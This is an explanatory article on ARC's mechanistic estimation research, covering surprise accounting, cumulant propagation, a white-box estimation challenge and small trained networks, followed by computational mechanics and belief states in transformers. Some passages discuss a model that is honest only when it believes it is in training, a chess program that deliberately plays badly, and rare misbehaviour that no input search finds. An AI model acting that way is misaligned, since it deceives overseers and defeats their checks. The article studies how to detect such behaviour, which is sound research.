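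The principle doesn't cover coincidences that chance would produce anyway. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, points out that ten bits can pick out any one of about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be true by chance.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has suggested a more troubling case. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of +1s and −1s, with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore seems committed to saying that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason why it is true. This doesn't refute the principle, and any refutation would be hard, because there could always be an explanation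 that nobody has found yet.

### Scoring an explanation in bits

If an explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network, researchers need a way to tell a good one from a bad one. Before the MSP, ARC proposed surprise accounting, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of behaviour it leaves unexplained, and counts a lower total as better.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves each receive all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each of those outputs could have been 0 or 1, which leaves 256 bits of surprise.

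| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three-quarters of the time, so after the first observation each output leaves only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and reduces the total surprise by hardly more than that. The last observation takes seven bits and completes the explanation, because we can now see that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other. For any input, one of the two halves outputs 1, so the OR gate always outputs 1.

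The same accounting can show when memorisation is the best available explanation. For a network that memorised Zhang and colleagues' random labels, a list of the labels leaves nothing unexplained, and no other explanation is likely to have a much lower total. For a network trained on the true labels, describing the general patterns it uses could give a much lower total than listing the labels.

Surprise accounting resembles the compression bounds described earlier, but those would allow replacing the circuit with a simpler one that always outputs 1, while surprise accounting tries to explain why this particular circuit does so. Counting one bit of surprise for the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely to begin with. ARC acknowledged that this choice was somewhat arbitrary and that it had not solved the general problem. The total also depends on the language used to describe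 the circuit, so Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to "simplicity" applies here too.

### How an explanation bears on generalisation

For ARC, the surprising fact about a trained network is that its training loss is far lower than that of a random network. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that if we knew why a model is accurate on its training data, we could predict where that accuracy will fail.

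Wang and Murfet's bracket task illustrates the argument. Some networks learned to check whether the brackets were correctly nested, and others learned only to count them. No number of runs on training sequences could distinguish the two kinds of network, but explanations of their success could. An explanation for a counting network has to include both that the network compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets and that every training sequence with equal numbers happens to be correctly nested. The second fact is about the data and does not hold for a sequence such as "))((", so the rest of the explanation implies that the network will get that sequence wrong. The explanation for a nesting network would not depend on that fact, so it would predict continued success.

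Christiano is mainly concerned about a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, the corresponding example is a chess program that deliberately plays badly in certain positions. ARC's estimate of the program's chance of winning should fall in those positions, because whatever causes the bad play is part of the mechanism that determines whether the program wins. The estimator would not show that the bad play was deliberate.

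In principle, the method also covers ordinary generalisation to new data from the same source. Expected test loss is an average over inputs, so if the source has an exact mathematical description, a mechanistic method could estimate the loss from the weights without any test examples. For the network that memorised random labels, the explanation would give no reason to expect more than 10% accuracy on new images.

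Photographs and text have no such description. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning about their source from samples, and then reasoning mechanistically about the network. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the network's parameters to look good to us, or even to deceive us, whereas nothing has shaped nature in this way. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, which is in fact 0, and we want to know how often an input exceeds 3. Counting such inputs takes about 69 times as many samples as estimating the average and calculating the answer from the curve, for the same accuracy. But if extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve implies, the calculation will be wrong however many samples we use. ARC has spent little time on this part of the problem.

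ARC does not try to explain why training finds solutions that generalise. The "train and explain" version of the MSP is supposed to hold for every training algorithm, including one designed to find peculiar networks, so it can't imply that training prefers networks that generalise. Christiano says in the comments that other researchers adjust the architecture, the data or the training procedure in the hope that the model will behave well in new situations, while ARC wants to estimate how a model would behave in those situations and train directly on the estimate. That could work even if ordinary training tended to produce models that behave badly. In the bracket task, singular learning theory tries to predict which rule a network will learn, while ARC's method would take a given network and work out how it behaves on the omitted sequences.

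### Christiano's two bets

According to Christiano, ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When people simulate billiard balls or count prime numbers, the results often surprise them, but in nearly every case someone eventually works out why. Machine learning is the exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing the model. Christiano thinks such a model differs from other computational systems only in its complexity, and that the first bet is very likely right.

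The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians found and explained their phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, and ARC hopes that it can also find their explanations. Christiano thinks the chance of this is less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

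The history of mathematics is better evidence for the first bet than for the second. Mathematicians tend to choose problems that look as if they might have an answer, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not anyone could explain it.

Even if both bets are right, explanations might not take the form that ARC expects. Vaintrob thinks studying independence assumptions is productive but sees little evidence that they are the natural way to explain networks. He asks, for example, which assumption would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in an image classifier. Hilton replied that ARC should not be too attached to any specific form of explanation, and that its research had been moving towards less specific ones.

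### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's reply

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that its plan could work. He puts the ambitious version's chance of success at about zero. He worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, and no analysis of the weights can recover those events. An explanation of the network has to include such a regularity as a brute fact. But if it can include brute facts freely, it could also include the fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and then it would be useless for detecting deception.

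At the time, ARC planned to give the search for explanations a limited computing budget and a score that rewarded explaining the most important things first. Matolcsi calls the problem of dividing this budget "capacity allocation". Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards, but if the score rewarded such discoveries, the search could spend its whole budget on physics the model doesn't know and never reach the reasoning that matters for safety.

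One early answer was that gradient descent already determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from others, so a well-designed score for explanations might do the same for an explanation. But gradient descent only has to make the model perform well, whereas a search for explanations must also reliably uncover deception, even when this doesn't help explain the model's performance.

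In 2026, ARC replied to Matolcsi with a revised plan to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For example, losing its queen lowers a chess program's chances by an amount that follows from the rules of chess and the two players' programs, so ARC no longer treats that amount as a brute fact. The explanation only has to capture the structure the network has learned. The estimator handles the endless unimportant details and can work out more of them when it has more time, as with the 1,024 cases above. Under this plan, nobody has to divide a budget between things to explain.

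ARC allows brute facts only in the description of the data, and it prefers simple ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. A claim that the model always behaves well on request is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it. Matolcsi asked how an analysis of the weights could explain a success that depends on a Python interpreter or the contents of the internet. ARC would learn facts about those tools from data, alongside other facts about the environment.

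This answers the question of what an explanation should cover, at least for systems that are entirely computational. The answer is less complete for real data, where ARC concedes that it must still decide which facts to model. ARC proposes to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, reasoning that this should include everything the model could have learned about the environment. Nobody has tested whether this separates facts about the world from the model's own reasoning. In reply to ARC's update, Matolcsi wrote that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

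The revised plan also makes the second bet harder to win, because explaining all of a network's learned structure is a larger task than explaining selected parts of it. According to the reply, the agenda now looks more ambitious and the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. Those steps are unfinished. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC has no settled way to describe or use network structure that a general-purpose estimator misses, and does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

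## Which networks can ARC's methods explain so far?

ARC can explain some wide networks with random weights, meaning that it can deduce their average output from the weights with less computation than sampling needs to estimate it. Trained networks are much harder to explain. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

### A single ReLU unit

ARC's method for random networks is called cumulant propagation. It tracks the probability distribution of the units' activations from layer to layer, rather than running individual inputs through the network, and describes that distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure departures from one. For a single quantity, the third cumulant measures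 how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are.

Suppose the network's inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Each unit in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum z of these inputs, and z is also Gaussian, whatever the weights. A ReLU unit outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the unit's mean output is

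∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ.

The mean square of the output is σ²/2, so its variance is σ²/2 − σ²/(2π), or about 0.341σ². The average output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of the means, so calculating it requires only the means. This calculation is exact, even if the weights are trained.

A second hidden layer makes an approximation necessary. For example, a second-layer unit might compute ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂) are the outputs of two first-layer units. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating it as Gaussian gives the second-layer unit a mean output of 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329, which is 17% higher than the true value of 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282. The difference isn't Gaussian, because it is exactly 0 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

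Higher cumulants can correct some of this error. The distribution of h₁ − h₂ is symmetric, so its third cumulant is zero, and its fourth, κ₄, is about 0.559. The leading correction to the mean output is −κ₄/(24s³√(2π)), where s is the standard deviation of h₁ − h₂. This is about −0.017 and lowers the estimate to 0.313, which is still 11% too high.

Width helps much more. If the second-layer unit receives the sum of 128 independent differences like this one, divided by √128, the variance stays the same but κ₄ is 128 times smaller. The correction then falls to about 0.0001. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to Gaussian, so a few low-order cumulants describe each unit's input well in a wide random network.

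### Passing cumulants through the layers

For the full network, the calculation begins with the cumulants of the input. The means are 0, the covariance matrix is the identity, and all higher cumulants are 0. The effect of a weight matrix W on the cumulants can be calculated exactly. It changes the means μ to Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ to WΣWᵀ. A third-order cumulant involves three units, so W acts on it three times, once for each unit.

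The activation function is harder because it isn't linear. The remedy is to write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when their argument is a standard Gaussian. With u = z/σ, the expansion of a ReLU begins

ReLU(z) = σ[0.399 + 0.5u + 0.199(u² − 1) − 0.017(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) + …].

The first term is the mean output calculated above. The other terms give the covariance between two units' outputs. If their inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the covariance of the outputs is

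σ²(0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …).

In a random network of width n, ρ is typically around 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. At that width the second term is about 2% of the first, so the simplest versions of the algorithm keep the first term and drop the rest. More generally, the user chooses a maximum order K, and the algorithm discards all cumulants above that order and repeats the procedure for the next layer. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

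This fails if done naively, because a unit's variance is its covariance with itself. In that case ρ = 1, and the first term alone gives 0.25σ² instead of 0.341σ², which is 27% too low at any width. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC therefore also expand powers of the activation function, which gives exact variances for Gaussian inputs. When K is odd, they also keep one number that summarises the next order. With K = 1, for example, they track the total variance alongside the means. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

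ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 without these details. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC discovered them only because it had set itself the goal of outperforming sampling.

### How much cheaper than sampling?

Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), feed-forward networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their networks have L hidden layers of width n. They draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to set weights before training. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over Gaussian inputs. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes an input and averages over the weights, which would not help here because that average is zero for every output.

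They proved two theorems about the mean squared error, averaged over the random weights. Both hold as n grows, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. Sampling reaches an error of ε² in n²/ε² steps, up to constant factors. By the first theorem, cumulant propagation can match this for any tolerance that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. By the second, if ε² is also no larger than about 1/n², a more efficient version needs only n/ε² steps, a factor of n fewer than sampling.

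The method improves on sampling because its error falls quickly as K increases. Keeping cumulants up to order K gives an error of about 1/n^K. The basic algorithm takes about n^(K+1) steps, and from K = 3 onwards a compressed way of storing the highest-order cumulants reduces this to n^K. Sampling would need n^K runs of n² steps each to reach the same error, which is n² times as many steps as the compressed version, ignoring constants. The theorem guarantees only a factor of n because a slightly stricter error tolerance may require the next value of K, which takes n times as many steps.

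The theorems don't cover the ReLU networks that Wu and colleagues tested, because ReLU is not a polynomial, but the researchers expect the proofs to extend to it. They used five random seeds and estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. The more efficient versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers of width 256, and usually by a factor of 10 to 100 on networks with four. The best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same error. The activation functions GELU and tanh gave similar results.

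These figures count arithmetic operations, but ARC's unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling. The advantage also shrinks with depth. At eight hidden layers and width 256, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow, deep networks, adding higher cumulants could increase the error.

### Rare events

The advantage is larger for rare events, which matter most to ARC. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They ran cumulant propagation with K = 3 on networks of width 256, using about as much compute as 5,695 random samples.

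About 5,700 samples would miss an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 99% of the time. The sampling estimate's typical error would be about ten times the true probability, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error below 30% at such probabilities. It remained better than every alternative Wu and colleagues tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

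The algorithm can do this because it doesn't have to observe the event. If a threshold unit's input is close to Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7, it exceeds 3 about nine times in a million. The estimate depends on the means, variances and lopsidedness the algorithm has already calculated, and would be badly wrong if the tail of the distribution had a cause that these quantities don't capture.

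Estimates of this kind could also be used in training. Suppose a network produces a disastrous output for one input in a million. A training run on 100,000 examples has about a 90% chance of not including such an input, so gradient descent usually has nothing to correct. A mechanistic estimate of the loss would include the probability of the disastrous output, and because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent could reduce that probability. ARC expects models trained this way to generalise differently, because the estimates make different kinds of errors from sampling.

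In a first trial, Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. Gradient descent on the mechanistic estimate worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this is because the student's weights stop being random as it learns.

### The problem of depth

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the network's output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random MLPs as the number of layers grows, or at fixed width as the tolerance shrinks to zero. ARC's matching sampling principle (MSP) therefore remains unproven even for random networks.

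ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 to find better algorithms. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average activations of the last layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. The organisers changed the shape of the networks between rounds. If the conjecture is right, the ratio L/n determines how hard a shape is for cumulant propagation.

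| Round | Width | Hidden layers | L/n | What did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Cumulant propagation combined with small learned networks, according to ARC |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Mostly variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulant propagation, in one participant's tests; no final results |

The assessment of Phase 1 comes from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Several strong entries in that round used carefully chosen inputs instead of random ones. For example, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same fixed set of points, arranged evenly on a sphere, and reported a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling. This method is deterministic, but it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense because it assumes that the network behaves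 on other inputs as it does on the chosen ones.

Cumulant methods improved during Phase 1 but remained less accurate than running the network on a carefully chosen set of inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, describes a team that replaced the full set of fourth-order cumulants with a few fitted summaries. This reduced the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's third-order algorithm. By the team's own measurements, the remaining error was still about eight times the error from using the chosen inputs.

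AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make cumulant methods more competitive. The new shape has the same ratio L/n as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. With K = 3, the conjectured limit on the error is 512 times lower than for the Phase 1 shape. Submissions are due by 17 October 2026.

*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a participant ranked around tenth, is the most detailed account of Phase 2 so far. On the public leaderboard, tracking only means and covariances gave a mean squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third-order cumulants reduced it to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and approximating the fourth order with little extra compute roughly halved it again. 504aldo estimates that the final version scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on a measure that combines error and compute.

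ARC's published third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget. Most of its computation goes into carrying the departures from a Gaussian that arise at each layer through all the later ones. 504aldo found no easy way to avoid this, since leaving out even one layer's contribution made the final error about four times as large. Instead, 504aldo reduced the computation by reorganising it and compressing the contributions from earlier layers.

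504aldo also fitted a table of constants to eight example networks and doesn't know why the approximation to the fourth order works. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. A good score therefore isn't necessarily progress towards explaining networks.

### Why training breaks the method

Cumulant propagation works on these networks because their weights are random. It can go wrong when they aren't. Suppose training has made half of a layer's 256 units copies of h₁ and the other half copies of h₂. A second-layer unit that takes the average of the first half minus the average of the second half receives exactly h₁ − h₂. The layer's width doesn't make this input any closer to Gaussian, so the Gaussian estimate is 17% too high, as in the earlier example with two units.

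According to ARC, training can make particular high-order cumulants much more important. Calculating all of them would take far too much computation. A network of width 256 has about 180 million distinct fourth-order cumulants in each layer, and the number grows rapidly with the order. An estimator for trained networks would need advice about which ones to track, and ARC hopes to update that advice with each training step. ARC compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and a training step as the inductive step. It has a method for the base case when networks are wide and shallow enough, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

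The advice could be a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. In the example with duplicated units, this distribution would specify that the units come in two groups and treat only the remaining variation as random. ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its behaviour would then depend on patterns in the scrambled result that no description of the original weights would reveal.

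Simple versions of the method can be used to train some small networks. Fischer and colleagues (2022), cited by Wu and colleagues, propagated means and covariances through small networks and used the results to train them on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They described the images of each digit by a separate mean and covariance. Their success in training doesn't show that the method estimates a network's average output more accurately than sampling, which would be a stronger result.

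### Trained networks with 10 to 432 parameters

ARC has also tried to explain trained networks directly. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden units after each:

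h(t+1) = ReLU(A h(t) + b x(t)),

where h holds the hidden units' values, x(t) is the next number, and A and b are trained weights. After the last number, a further weight matrix gives each position a score, and the highest score is the network's answer.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
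| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood, with some doubt |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly understood |

ARC judges an explanation of such a network by using it to estimate the network's accuracy. One test is whether this estimate is as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. The other is surprise accounting, where ARC claims full understanding if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

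The smallest network takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version of this network by hand. Its two hidden units end up with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. For 3 and then 5, these values are 2 and 0. The output weights turn them into a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly outputs the position of the 3.

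The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, the network answers correctly as long as one particular coefficient is larger than the other. In the other two, the coefficients must be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only in a thin wedge of inputs, about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Reaching the same precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

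The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities between coefficients for 22. ARC considers this total a plausible match for the amount of optimisation that training performed, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but it has not measured the match.

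Checking every region becomes infeasible in longer calculations because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, which made its estimate about as efficient as sampling. ARC also used the analysis to construct an improved network with 99.99% accuracy.

ARC worked out what several hidden units do in the 432-parameter network. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, or zero if no earlier number was positive. Others compare the latest number with the largest of a group that leaves out one earlier number. ARC extended this idea to a handmade network with 22 hidden units, which is 99% accurate.

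But building a network that performs the task does not explain the trained one. ARC found sparse, easily interpreted connections in only five of the 16 hidden units, and most of the others had dense connections. ARC also ignored the errors in its approximations, so it had no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Sampling ten thousand random lists would measure that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has issued a public challenge to match sampling on this network mechanistically, and says it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

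The four-layer random networks on which ARC beat sampling have about 330,000 weights, so the number of parameters isn't the main obstacle. ARC could ignore everything beyond a few cumulants in those networks, but in the 432-parameter network it has to find out which details matter.

ARC's researchers have also studied rare outputs in trained transformers. In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models*, Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2025) tried to estimate how often a small language model's top prediction would be a particular token, when the probability was too low for ordinary sampling. They drew the inputs from precisely specified distributions.

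They compared two kinds of method for estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects for the oversampling. For example, a standard Gaussian exceeds 5 about three times in ten million. If we draw from a Gaussian centred on 5 instead, about half the draws exceed 5. We count each of those draws as its density under the original Gaussian divided by its density under the new one, and count the rest as zero. The average over all the draws estimates the original probability. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations or output scores, and uses that distribution to calculate the probability of the rare output.

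Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But it is less mechanistic, because it depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour. That would be a serious weakness if a model misbehaved only on inputs that no search could find. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such inputs, but it still relies on sampled activations and on the fitted distribution being accurate far into its tail.

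## What internal structure does computational mechanics predict?

Computational mechanics predicts that a network trained to predict the next token will keep a running estimate of the hidden state of the process that generates its data. This estimate is a probability distribution called a belief state. How the belief states for different contexts should be arranged depends only on the process, so researchers can work out the arrangement before training a network.

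Computational mechanics comes from the physics of chaos. Around 1980, physicists studying turbulence wanted to infer a fluid's dynamics from records of its velocity at one point. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield, 2017) recounts that they learned to reconstruct a system's geometry from such a record, and later its equations of motion. But they got the right equations only if they had guessed the right mathematical form, and a wrong guess didn't help them find a better one. Crutchfield and Young looked for a description that required no such guess. Their *Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989) was the first paper on the subject, according to the reading list *Computational Mechanics Lectures*.

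### Causal states

Their rule was to ignore any difference between two pasts that makes no difference to the future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if

Pr(future | past) = Pr(future | past′) for every possible future.

Suppose a process emits 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin flip, and repeats. A typical stretch is 011010010. Someone who has watched long enough knows where the process is in its cycle, and nothing else about the past helps predict what comes next. All long pasts therefore fall into three causal states, depending on whether a 0, a 1 or a coin flip comes next.

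The statistical complexity of a process is the average information stored in its causal states, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of time spent in each state. It measures how much memory a perfect predictor needs, not how random the process is.

| Process | Randomness (bits per token) | Statistical complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| Strict alternation of 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, then 1, then a coin flip | 1/3 | 1.58 |

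A fair coin has zero statistical complexity because every past leads to the same forecast. Skalse instead relies on a measure of complexity that is greatest for random sequences, the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. In *Between order and chaos*, Crutchfield (2011) therefore calls program length a measure of randomness, not structure.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states predict as well as the whole past does, and that no other equally good set of states needs less memory. A predictor that merges pasts from two causal states has to blend two different forecasts, which is less accurate on average than using the right forecast each time. A perfect predictor must therefore separate at least the causal states, though it may draw further distinctions that don't improve its forecasts. The proof assumes that the process produces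 discrete tokens and that its statistics don't change over time. The states are "causal" only in a weak sense, since the definition concerns what regularly follows what, not the effects of intervening.

### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model is a process with unobserved states that emits a token each time it moves between them. The example has three hidden states: A (0 comes next), B (1 comes next) and C (a coin flip comes next). For each token x, a matrix Tₓ lists the probability of emitting x and moving to each state, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state:

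T₀ = [0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0; ½, 0, 0], T₁ = [0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; ½, 0, 0].

The top row of T₀, for example, means that from A the process always emits 0 and moves to B. The bottom rows mean that from C it emits either token with probability ½ and returns to A.

Now consider an observer who knows these matrices but not the current state. The observer's belief is a row vector η = (a, b, c) containing the probabilities of A, B and C. After seeing token x, the observer multiplies the belief by the matrix for that token and divides by the sum of the entries:

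η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1),

where 1 is a column of ones. The divisor ηTₓ1 is the probability that the observer had given to x. This is Bayes' rule in matrix form.

Suppose the observer starts with a uniform belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the first token is 0. Multiplying by T₀ gives (1/6, 1/3, 0), and dividing by the sum, 1/2, gives (1/3, 2/3, 0). State B is twice as likely as A because A always emits 0 and moves to B, while C emits 0 only half the time and moves to A. If the next token is 1, multiplying by T₁ gives (0, 0, 2/3), which normalises to (0, 0, 1). The observer now knows that the process is in C, where the next token is a coin flip, and will know the state at every later step.

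Repeating this for every possible sequence gives only seven belief states.

| Tokens seen | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 or 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

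These belief states and the moves between them form a second machine, which tracks the observer's beliefs about the process that makes the data. That process has three states, and the belief machine has seven. The observer passes through the four uncertain states at most once each, then cycles through the three certain ones, which match the causal states. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes temporary states like these four as the computational effort needed to synchronise with the process.

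The belief machine can have far more states than the process itself. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin with a 60% chance of heads and one with a 40% chance, then flips the chosen coin forever. The process has two hidden states, one for each coin. After any sequence of flips, the odds in favour of the first coin are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference can be any whole number, so there are infinitely many belief states. They lie on a line between certainty about one coin and certainty about the other, and never reach either end.

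With three hidden states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-state process called Mess3, in which no token ever rules out a state. Each token maps the whole triangle of beliefs to a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Repeating this over many tokens produces copies within copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal. The process's belief geometry is the set of all reachable beliefs, viewed as points in the triangle.

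### Why a network should hold beliefs

The probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief. The observer calculates the probability that the next tokens are x, y, z as ηTₓT_yT_z1. A belief halfway between two others therefore gives forecasts halfway between theirs, for futures of every length. In the example, the belief after 10 is midway between certainty of A and certainty of B, so all its forecasts are midway between those for A and B. Distances and directions in the belief geometry thus reflect how different pasts change the forecasts.

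Shai and colleagues predict that this geometry will appear in a transformer's residual stream up to a linear map. More exactly, if a is the vector of activations for some context and η is the correct belief, a single matrix W and a single vector c should satisfy

η ≈ Wa + c

for all contexts. The map can stretch, rotate or shift the geometry, but it can't bend it. Its inputs may come from one layer or from several layers together. In small transformers, they report finding such maps.

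Training directly scores only next-token forecasts, but the predicted belief states also distinguish contexts that have the same next-token forecast. In the table, the next token has a 50% chance of being 0 after no tokens, after 10 and after 01. But the chance that the next two tokens are both 0 is 1/6 after no tokens, zero after 10 and 1/2 after 01. A predictor that stored only its last forecast would treat these three contexts alike and make worse forecasts one token later.

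This reasoning amounts to a proof for a recurrent network, which carries only its internal state from one token to the next. If the network discards a distinction that will matter later, it can't recover that distinction. Shai and colleagues use a result from Shalizi and Crutchfield to conclude that, to predict the next token as well as possible, a recurrent network must keep everything about the past that bears on the future.

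A transformer doesn't have to do this, because attention lets it look back at earlier positions. In the example, any three consecutive tokens reveal where the process is in its cycle. A transformer could reread the last three tokens at each position and calculate the next forecast from them, without recording at any earlier position how 10 differs from 01. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers than for recurrent networks. They hypothesise that each position's residual stream, taken across all layers, holds the full belief, so this step in the argument is an assumption.

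The theory also doesn't imply that a network represents its beliefs linearly. A network could encode them in a curved or scrambled form and decode them when needed. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Goldstein built by hand, which solves one of their prediction tasks perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. A transformer's final step doesn't give a reason to expect linearity either, because it reads the logarithms of the probabilities linearly from the activations, up to an additive constant, whereas the probabilities are linear in the belief.

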